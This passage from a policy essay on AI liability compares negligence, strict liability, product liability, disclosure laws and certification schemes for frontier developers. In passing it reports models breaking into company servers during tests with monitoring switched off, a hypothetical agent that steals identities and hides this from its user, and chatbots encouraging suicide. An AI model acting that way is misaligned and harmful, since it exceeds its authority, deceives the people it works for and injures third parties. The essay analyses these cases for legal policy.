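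The objection is stronger for open-weight models. SB 1047 would have made the original developer take reasonable care over modified copies, unless someone had retrained them with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million. At the rental price assumed earlier, that much computing costs about $40 million. Someone else could therefore have spent $30 million changing a downloaded model, and the company that published it would still have needed to show it had taken reasonable care against dangerous changes. Critics also attacked the shutdown rule as a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, although the final bill only required developers to be able to shut down copies they controlled.

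Some companies would probably have responded by publishing the weights of fewer models. For most models, that would be a loss, because researchers and small firms build on them. But the rule is meant to make developers reconsider publishing the weights of a model that could help a novice make a pathogen.

### Courts that decide too early

Kevin Frazier makes the best case that it is too early for AI liability in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The article appeared shortly after a federal judge let a mother sue Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot. Frazier considers lawsuits like this one warranted and grants that negligence law has adapted well to earlier technologies. But he argues that AI safety practices are still changing, and that judges without technical training could settle on a bad standard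 that shapes the industry for years.

Frazier doesn't trust state legislators much more. They were considering over 1,000 bills about AI, and one in Rhode Island would have made developers pay for some injuries even if they had taken considerable care. Frazier wants Congress to set clear national rules.

But courts can still decide who is liable without new liability laws. Negligence law already applies, and the Character.AI case went ahead under existing law. *The California Report* gives an older example from 1988, when a graduate student released a program that spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of all computers on the internet within a day. No rules for internet security existed, so the case went to a criminal court, which convicted the student but could do nothing about the weaknesses the program had exploited.

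Frazier's concern is therefore a better argument for a legislature to define reasonable care than for it to leave the subject alone. Disclosure could help with that definition. Transformer suggests that judges and juries may later learn the industry's normal practice from published safety policies. Supporters of transparency could sensibly seek disclosure first and new liability once there is a recognised standard to enforce. Their objection to liability should weaken as disclosure helps establish that standard.

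### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

The case against adding liability is stronger if disclosure alone makes companies more careful. *The California Report* suggests that disclosure could lead to a "race to the top", in which companies adopt better safety practices because everyone can see which ones have fallen behind.

Some of the best-known evidence on disclosure comes from food. Compulsory labels reduced the market share of the fattiest salad dressings. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades, and the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and attributed the apparent fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak, which had made illness unusually high in the years before the grades. Restaurants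 are also an easier case for disclosure than frontier AI, because an inspector awards the grade and a diner who dislikes it can eat somewhere else. A frontier developer writes its own safety framework, and the people most at risk may not be its customers.

The tobacco industry shows what happens without disclosure. According to *The California Report*, cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the evidence. When Congress required a warning in 1966, companies successfully lobbied to keep it to one mild line. Lawsuits eventually made the internal evidence public, and in 1998 the four largest companies agreed to a settlement estimated to cost them $200 billion or more over 25 years.

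*The California Report* treats this as a lesson in the need for early transparency and independent checks. The history also supports liability, because litigation revealed what the companies knew, although it took decades and came too late for many smokers. There was no early disclosure law, so this case can't show what one would have achieved without lawsuits behind it.

The same document cites seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as successes, but none of them worked mainly through disclosure. The United States required carmakers to fit seat belts from 1968. A builder who publishes the dimensions of a dangerous staircase still violates the building code. These examples are good evidence that an industry can thrive under safety rules, but they support standards more than transparency.

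Disclosure rules also need enforcement of their own. *The California Report* cites evidence that many people don't report bad reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it. Aviation regulators get more reports by keeping them confidential and offering some immunity from punishment. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 produces only statements of what companies intend, without proof that their precautions work.

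Disclosure seems most likely to change conduct when readers can check a company's claims and act on them. A developer's business customers can often do both, but outsiders usually can't, so someone with inspectors or legal powers has to act for them. Ball's version at least leaves courts free to respond to what developers reveal, while a16z's would give the public little information and make it harder for victims to use it.

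## The case for making developers pay for harm

A right to damages lets people injured by a model act on what its developer reveals. The prospect of paying damages also gives the developer a reason to spend money on preventing harm, though the strength of that reason depends on the kind of harm.

### Lawsuits or regulators

Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identified four questions that help decide whether a society should control a danger mainly through lawsuits or through safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

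Liability makes better use of developers' knowledge than safety rules do. Officials who write a safety rule have to know which precautions work, whereas a developer that expects to pay for harm can use its own knowledge to find the cheapest way to prevent it. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI knew that it had left off the monitoring that might have caught its agents. A regulator could not have ordered OpenAI to turn on the monitoring without first learning that it existed. This advantage shrinks when the developer lacks the knowledge too, as Anthropic did when it didn't know how its models would behave in tests.

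Victims might not sue, because they may not notice an intrusion or be able to trace an attack to one model. Suppose a $2 million precaution would prevent $5 million of harm, but victims recover damages for only a quarter of the harm. The precaution would then save the developer only $1.25 million in damages, less than it costs, so the developer would have no financial reason to take it. Courts could correct for this by quadrupling the damages, but they would have to know how many victims never sue.

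Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator needs staff even in years when nobody is. But lawsuits are expensive. By several estimates, the American system uses up a dollar or more in legal costs and people's time for every dollar a victim receives. There are also few enough frontier developers to supervise cheaply. Thirty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year.

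Catastrophic harm differs most from ordinary harm in whether the developer can pay for it, and this is the main reason not to rely on lawsuits alone. Shavell concluded that liability is well suited to typical accidents, but that major hazards to health and the environment call for direct regulation.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Lawyers call a company "judgment proof" if it can't pay all the damages it might owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company may take too little care, because it can't lose more than its assets, however large the damages.

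Suppose a frontier model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The precaution saves society $5 billion on average, five times what it costs. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so under strict liability the precaution saves it only $250 million on average, and it will decline to spend the $1 billion. Doubling the damages would change nothing, because the developer already stands to lose everything it has.

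Negligence gives a developer more reason to take the precaution in this example, provided a court would count it as part of reasonable care. Under strict liability, a developer that takes the precaution still loses everything if the disaster happens anyway, while under negligence it would owe nothing. The precaution therefore removes the whole 1 per cent chance of ruinous damages under negligence, instead of half of it, and is worth twice as much to the company.

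| Developer's worth | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it buy the $1 billion precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $250 million | $500 million | No |
| $150 billion | $750 million | $1.5 billion | Only under negligence |
| $300 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | Yes |

A company's market value may also overstate what victims could collect. Much of a young developer's value reflects investors' hopes for future profits, which might vanish after a disaster.

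Legislators could try to ensure that developers can pay for the harm they cause, though Shavell found drawbacks in each method. Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the developer would buy the precaution. If the insurer can't see how careful the company is, an insured company may take even less care than an uninsured one that could lose its own assets. Insurers can check whether a company has installed a safety device more easily than how well it trains its staff, and a developer's safety depends a lot on staff decisions, such as whether to stop a test after an alarm. Insurers are also unlikely to offer $1 trillion of cover.

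Requiring developers to hold a minimum level of assets would shut out smaller firms, including some that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause on average. Legislators could also make a parent company or investor share the liability, which helps most when the parent or investor controls what the developer does.

Kierans and colleagues draw lessons for AI from fields including nuclear power, which combines some of these ideas. American reactor operators must buy insurance and promise to pay into a shared fund if any of them has a serious accident. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. If five frontier developers each promised $20 billion, they could cover only a tenth of a $1 trillion disaster, but each would have a reason to watch how carefully the others worked.

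A regulator can avoid the payment problem by requiring the precaution, whatever the company is worth. But the regulator has to know about the precaution. And a company that obeys every rule pays nothing for the $5 billion of expected harm that remains, so it may still build a model whose benefits don't justify the danger.

### Strict liability

In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argues, contrary to Frazier, that uncertainty favors liability. People disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is, so they will struggle to agree in advance on how much caution a safety rule should require. A liability rule doesn't require that agreement, because if the optimists are right, AI will cause little harm and developers will pay little.

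Weil prefers strict liability because courts ask narrow questions about negligence. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build such a model at all, given how little anyone knew about making it safe. Under strict liability, the company has to consider that question itself, because it will pay for the harm whether or not a court would find it negligent.

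This is a good answer to the table above, which assumes that the court knows about the $1 billion precaution. If the court does not know about it, the developer has no reason to buy it under negligence, but under strict liability it has at least a reason in proportion to what it can pay.

Weil also helped to design the Rhode Island bill that Frazier criticised, SB 358, which is narrower than a general rule of strict liability. If a user told an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent stole people's identities and hid this from the user, the victims would at present have to prove that some specific precaution by the developer would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended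 it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

None of this solves the payment problem. In a longer article, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Weil combines strict liability with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's loss. When a smaller accident brings a developer to court, the court could then also charge it for the catastrophe it risked. In the example, the $50 billion developer could not pay for $950 billion of the possible harm, and a 1 per cent chance of that harm is an expected loss of $9.5 billion. If the same flaw had a 50 per cent chance of causing a $10 million accident first, a court could add $19 billion to the damages for that accident. If courts reduced this sum in proportion to the risk, the $1 billion precaution would save the developer about as much as it saves society.

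This approach requires somebody to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, which brings back the disagreement that liability was supposed to avoid. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and this award would be 1,900 times the loss. Some catastrophes may also happen without a smaller accident first.

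### A model bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a draft bill that the institute, an advocacy group, offers to state legislatures. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that already includes blasting with explosives. A developer would have to pay for catastrophic harm no matter how careful it had been. Harm would be catastrophic if it involved at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths can be added together over twelve months, so 100 separate deaths caused by one company's chatbots within that period would qualify.

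Because the draft covers training, a model could trigger liability before release. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy or modified version. Victims could collect full damages from any frontier developer that had contributed to the model, and that developer would have to recover the others' shares itself. Distillation counts as a contribution, so a developer might have to pay for harm involving a rival's model trained on its own model's outputs. Deployers, users, cloud companies and universities would owe nothing under the act, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to customers.

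The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the draft, argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. That is a strong reason to relieve them of the burden. The summary also describes the possible harm as too large for any insurer to absorb. Yet the draft requires no insurance, reserves or minimum assets, and it exempts passive investors, whose money might otherwise help to pay. Under the draft, the $50 billion developer in the example would still decline the precaution. The draft would probably do more about disasters costing a few billion dollars, which the leading developers could pay for.

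### Repairing negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule, partly because it better accounts for a model's benefits to other people, but would have courts change it in two ways.

Negligence law protects people mainly against physical injury and damage to property, and only in narrow circumstances against purely financial or emotional harm. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have nobody to sue, because the developer owed no duty to prevent a purely financial loss and the agent isn't a legal person. Ramakrishnan would change this by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

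The other change would help victims prove carelessness. If a chatbot encourages a child towards suicide, the family would ordinarily have to find evidence of what the developer failed to do. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from such clearly wrong behaviour by the chatbot, without expert testimony. The developer could still defend itself by showing it had taken reasonable care.

That defence is the main difference from the Rhode Island bill, which also compares the model's conduct with a person's. If a careful developer's model steals from a stranger, Ramakrishnan would leave the stranger with the loss, while Weil would make the developer pay. Weil's answer seems fairer to the stranger, who had no say in the risk and gained nothing from it.

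### What product liability can miss

Under product liability, a company that makes or sells a defective product pays for the injuries the product causes, sometimes even if the company was careful. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, so it is unclear whether product liability covers AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion draft, would settle the question for frontier models by declaring that they are products and that their developers are manufacturers.

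Another problem, according to Ramakrishnan, is that product liability generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution. A developer that uses a model internally hasn't sold it, and neither has one that lets a thief copy the weights. A company that publishes weights free of charge may not have made a commercial sale either. Some dangerous models also aren't defective. For example, a model that is excellent at hacking works as intended even when its developer carelessly gives a criminal gang access to it.

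Product law also focuses a jury on the finished product and what its buyers could expect. In the Hugging Face breach, the victim wasn't using the model, and the more important questions were how OpenAI had run the test and why its monitoring was off. Negligence law suits these questions better because it is about the company's conduct.

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that any single rule can work for all of AI. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute, depending on the application and the type of harm. They also think a model's opacity matters less than many scholars suppose, because a court can judge whether a design was reasonable without knowing how the model reached a particular answer. Their approach is easier to apply to a self-driving car than to a frontier model, whose developer can't foresee all its uses. Legislators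 could still treat catastrophes differently from everyday harm.

The table shows roughly when the developer would pay under each of the more specific rules.

| Event | Negligence, with Ramakrishnan's changes | Product liability | Rhode Island bill | Future of Life Institute's strict liability draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model breaks into a company's servers during a test | If the developer was careless | Probably never | Probably | Only if the harm is catastrophic |
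| A customer's AI agent commits a fraud that its user could not have foreseen | If the developer was careless | Perhaps, if the model was defective | Yes | Only if the harm is catastrophic |
| A terrorist kills 200 people with help from a downloaded model | If publishing the weights was careless | Doubtful | No, because the user intended it | Yes, if the harm was foreseeable and came within five years |

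### American courts and legislatures

The best-known ruling so far came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case about the 14-year-old boy that prompted Frazier's article. The federal judge refused to dismiss the mother's claims and was willing to treat the chatbot app as a product for the claims about its design. Ramakrishnan takes the ruling as some initial evidence that people injured by egregious behaviour can get a negligence claim to a jury. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with four related ones, so no jury heard it.

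In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on one day that November. A suit that a bank filed in December is closer to the third-party harm that worries Weil. It alleges that ChatGPT supported a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. She had not chosen to use the product and could not have protected herself by switching to a competitor's.

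These cases show that victims can use existing law against AI companies, and that the prospect of a trial can lead companies to settle. They are weak evidence about how well the law would work after a catastrophe. Each concerns one victim or a few, a known chatbot and conversations that the court can read. After a biological attack, victims would have far more trouble tracing the harm to one model, and its developer might be able to pay for only a fraction of the damage. A settlement also gives other courts no ruling on what reasonable care requires.

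California now bars defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because an AI acted autonomously, and lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. In Congress, the proposed AI LEAD Act would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers in the most serious cases. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would limit their liability for events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The Future of Life Institute would make liability strict at a similar threshold. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that was careless but not reckless could avoid paying for a disaster while still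 owing damages for a smaller accident, which seems backwards. Fear of bankruptcy might be a reason to cap the damages a careless developer owes, but not to excuse the carelessness.

### European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles a question that American courts have left open. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. These powers partly solve the problem of evidence that only the developer holds.

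The directive has some of the gaps that Ramakrishnan finds in American product law. A company isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service, so it usually wouldn't be liable for a model still in testing. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A large company that publishes weights to attract paying customers might not qualify, so courts will have to decide what counts as commercial.

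Only individuals can claim under the directive. If a model shut down a power grid, someone injured in the blackout might have a claim, but the power company would not. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped both businesses and individuals prove negligence. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the power company would have to rely on its own country's negligence law.

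## Whether liability discourages developers from testing and disclosing

Under any liability rule, a victim's lawyer will want to see the developer's test records. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation of its GPT-4o model into one week, and that Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model had passed. Safety work can therefore help either side in court, and Ramakrishnan argues that developers have good reason to fear it will help the victim.

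If a developer's test finds a danger, the results can help a victim prove that the model could cause the kind of injury they suffered and that the developer knew this, both of which are otherwise hard to establish. Proof of knowledge can also lead to punitive damages. A company that cares only about its costs may therefore avoid looking for some dangers, write little down, or keep the results to itself. The fear of losing customers has the same effect.

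Makers of chemicals and cars face this temptation too, but regulators can require them to test their products and report hazards. Frontier developers in the United States mostly choose their own tests. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies on these companies to discover poorly understood dangers, such as a model evading human control. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that tort law should govern AI because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan writes that they are now emerging and calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

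### When a useful test costs the company money

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untested model will do $100 million of harm, and that victims will recover damages for 30 per cent of it because they can rarely prove carelessness. The developer expects to pay $30 million. Testing would reveal a fault that the developer could partly fix, cutting the harm to $60 million. But the test records would show what the developer knew, so victims would recover 60 per cent of that, or $36 million. Testing would spare the public $40 million of harm and cost the developer an extra $6 million, plus the price of the tests and the fix.

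The table shows how other rules would change the result, leaving out the price of the tests and the fix.

| Rule | Developer pays without testing | Developer pays after testing and a fix | Does testing save it money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $30 million | $36 million | No |
| Strict liability, and every victim wins | $100 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, but records help victims trace the harm, so they recover 90% instead of 50% | $50 million | $54 million | No |
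| Negligence with a duty to test and an expected fine of $10 million for not testing | $40 million | $36 million | Yes |
| Negligence, with missing records as evidence of fault, so victims recover 70% without them | $70 million | $36 million | Yes |
| Negligence, with test records kept out of court | $30 million | $18 million | Yes |
| Immunity for any tested model | $30 million | $0 | Yes, but the fix saves nothing |

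Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial solution at most, although victims would no longer have to prove carelessness. Evidence of recklessness would still increase punitive damages, and victims would still have to show that this particular developer's model had hurt them. A developer could make that harder by publishing the weights, since downloaded copies are hard to trace. A jury in a negligence case might hold this riskier form of release against the developer, but Ramakrishnan argues that under strict liability nothing offsets the advantage of being hard to trace.

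A duty to test works only if the penalty is large enough and the duty specifies the tests in some detail. California's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, so one fine would not outweigh the $6 million in the example.

Developers have less to gain from avoiding tests if missing records count as evidence of fault. Courts can already partly do this. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A court could likewise find a developer careless for skipping a test that its competitors also skip. The victim would still have to show that the test would have prevented the injury, but courts sometimes relax that requirement. Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled in 1998 that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind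 of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures go further and make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not employ independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such investigators. These penalties would give developers a reason to look for problems, though Ramakrishnan doubts that they would fully offset the reasons not to. They would also do little to deter a developer already facing a ruinous judgment. Such a developer might even take more risks, hoping that a more powerful model would earn enough to save it.

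### Evidence from aviation and medicine

Nobody has measured how much the fear of lawsuits reduces testing by frontier developers. Kierans and colleagues think that good records help a responsible company. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation can significantly reduce an operator's liability. In the example, a record of prompt repairs might lower the victims' share of recovered damages instead of doubling it. Developers' conduct so far has been mixed. Anthropic searched its old test runs and disclosed break-ins that two of its victims hadn't noticed, while OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki until Reuters reported it.

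Since 1976 American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not impose a penalty, unless a crime or an accident was involved. The system has received more than two million reports. A 2001 Danish law went further by requiring aviation staff to report, while keeping the reports confidential and not punishing people for mistakes they reported themselves. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system.

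The Danish figures compare one country before and after a change, and they count reports rather than accidents prevented, but a sixtyfold rise is hard to explain as chance. More importantly, these schemes protect individual workers from regulators and employers, but don't stop passengers from suing the airline after a crash. They are therefore good evidence for protecting an engineer who reports a mistake at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence for protecting OpenAI from lawsuits by people its models harm.

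Hospitals are a closer comparison because they face lawsuits from the people they injure. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison hospitals, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too. A 2018 study compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that hadn't. Claims and legal costs improved at some of the four and worsened at none.

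Protecting only what a doctor says seems to work less well. Many American states have laws that keep a doctor's apology out of court. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues reported in 2019 that these laws did not substantially change surgeons' risk of being sued, and increased the risk for doctors who don't regularly perform surgery. An apology may alert a patient to an error that the patient can then prove with other evidence. Fear of lawsuits may also explain less of doctors' silence than doctors believe. A 2006 survey of over 2,600 American and Canadian doctors found similar attitudes to disclosing errors in both countries, although Canadian doctors are sued much less often.

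The hospital results suggest that a company can disclose its mistakes and compensate the people harmed without attracting ruinous claims. But patients usually know that they are ill and which hospital treated them. The victim of a break-in by an AI model may not know about it until the developer discloses it, so disclosure could lead to claims that would otherwise never have been made. Nor could any developer offer early compensation to everyone harmed in a catastrophe.

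### Protected reports

The mildest remedy is to protect the report from use in court without changing the victim's other rights. American law already does this for some hospital safety reports. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organisation, and courts generally can't use that analysis, but the patient's medical records remain available. The same rule for AI would protect a developer's report of a near miss but let a victim obtain the computer logs. The developer would be less afraid to write a frank analysis, and the victim would lose only a convenient summary of what went wrong.

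This protects reporting better than testing, because the victim could still obtain the raw test results. If legislators protected those too, as in the sixth row of the table, the developer would have a reason to test. Victims as a group would then bear $42 million of uncompensated harm, compared with $70 million if the developer never tested, but an individual victim who could have won with the records might be worse off.

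### Certification in return for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a larger reward for developers. Government would authorise private bodies to run voluntary certification for developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models, but not from civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball wants several certifiers, so that they can compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

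Ball's plan would make it safer for a developer to record weaknesses in its safeguards, because it could no longer be sued when criminals exploited them. The plan would do much less to encourage developers to look for faults in the model's own behaviour. In the Hugging Face breach, no customer had misused anything, so the developer's records could still be used against it. The protection is narrower than it first appears, which is good for victims but leaves much of Ramakrishnan's problem unsolved.

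California's SB 813, introduced in 2025 by State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed a similar bargain. The Attorney General would designate private organisations to certify AI models. In one version, certification was a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. In another, it created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The presumption is the better design because it rewards certification without letting a certificate settle the case. But a victim could still use the developer's records as evidence, so the developer would still have some reason not to create them.

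All such bargains depend on how strict the certifier is. If developers can choose among competing certifiers, they may prefer a lenient one. The public would then give up its right to sue in return for very little. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and government oversight of the certifiers would also help. Even so, developers that expect many lawsuits have the most to gain from a certificate, and they may also be the least deserving of one.

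### Outside testing without a shield for developers

A law can also require outside checks without giving the developer anything in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced such a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require any developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. This verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for internal use, and report at least every six months.

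The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad result. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This reverses the incentive in Ramakrishnan's argument, because the verifier would risk more by omitting a weakness from its report than by recording it.

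Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a week of refusing to cooperate could cost more than the $6 million the developer in the example spends on testing. The bill's definition of a reportable incident is broader than the state laws'. It includes the theft of weights and the loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach could well have qualified. Incident reports would be confidential, but state attorneys general could request them and sue over breaches of the reporting rules. Developers would probably be less comfortable reporting under this arrangement than pilots are reporting to NASA, because NASA is separate from the aviation regulator.

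The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no immunity for developers and says that the bill preserves generally applicable laws. The bill does protect verifiers: someone harmed by a catastrophe could sue one only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, proven by clear and convincing evidence. That may be necessary, since few small firms would certify a trillion-dollar risk if they could be sued for it. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier, and a verifier that was merely careless would owe victims nothing.

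Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for letting experts update their methods without new legislation. But he criticises its revenue test, which would exempt a company that spends heavily but has no revenue. The advocacy group Fathom, which has long promoted independent verification, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Without that power, a report that openly describes weaknesses might change little.

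Mandatory testing answers Ramakrishnan's argument most directly, because the developer no longer decides alone whether to look for dangers. A verifier will still miss some dangers that only the company's engineers suspect, so employees who report problems also need protection.

### What a shield would take away

Protection from liability makes some people bear losses that a careless company caused, and it can weaken the company's reason to fix known faults. In the last row of the table, a developer with immunity saves $30 million by testing but nothing by fixing what it finds. A law that grants protection should therefore require developers to fix the faults they find as well as test for them.

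Lawsuits also reveal information, and a liability shield would mean fewer lawsuits. Ramakrishnan cites research in which private lawyers' investigations helped to prompt car recalls, and notes that the prospect of larger damages gives victims a reason to look for evidence of wrongdoing. Fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from investigating its own products, but lawsuits can also expose what it already knows. A shield is easiest to justify where outside access and a legal duty to test replace the information that lawsuits would have produced.

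Nuclear power offers a precedent for limiting liability, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the American cap on damages does not reduce the harm an accident could cause. It guarantees quick payment up to a limit and leaves the public to bear any losses above it.

### The dispute over federal immunity in 2026

In September 2026, the AI companies and the Trump administration argued publicly over this question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on companies to slow AI development. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the companies were asking for a liability exemption and should not get one. Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* that Bessent called liability the best safeguard and warned Congress against giving the companies "a blank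 check".

Bessent repeated the refusal on CNBC the following week. Pringle (2026) reports in the Fortune article *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face breach and said the companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

The requests on record were mostly about antitrust law, not liability for harm. Amodei's essay asked the government for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request to Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption so that companies could slow down together. Senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. An exemption would let competitors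 agree on a pause without being sued for collusion, but it wouldn't stop a hospital from suing over an attack by one of their models. Bessent had better grounds for suspicion about OpenAI, which had supported the Illinois bill limiting liability for catastrophes.

Bessent is right to oppose a general immunity from liability. But safety policy can't rely only on the threat of lawsuits if that threat also makes companies reluctant to look for danger. A narrow antitrust waiver deserves separate consideration. Ball notes that developers who share safety information directly with each other risk breaking antitrust law, and suggests that a government office or private body could pass it between them. Either route could let one company warn another about a failure in its monitoring without weakening victims' legal claims. A broad waiver is riskier, because companies allowed to agree to slow down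 development might also agree to keep prices high or competitors out.

Some members of Congress wanted to move in the opposite direction. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. Its effect on testing would depend on how it made suing easier. Ramakrishnan's proposal would let juries infer carelessness from a model's behaviour. If victims could win that way, without the developer's records, the developer would lose less by keeping records. In the example, once victims can recover compensation for more than 60 per cent of the harm an untested model causes, testing and fixing the model always reduces what the developer pays.
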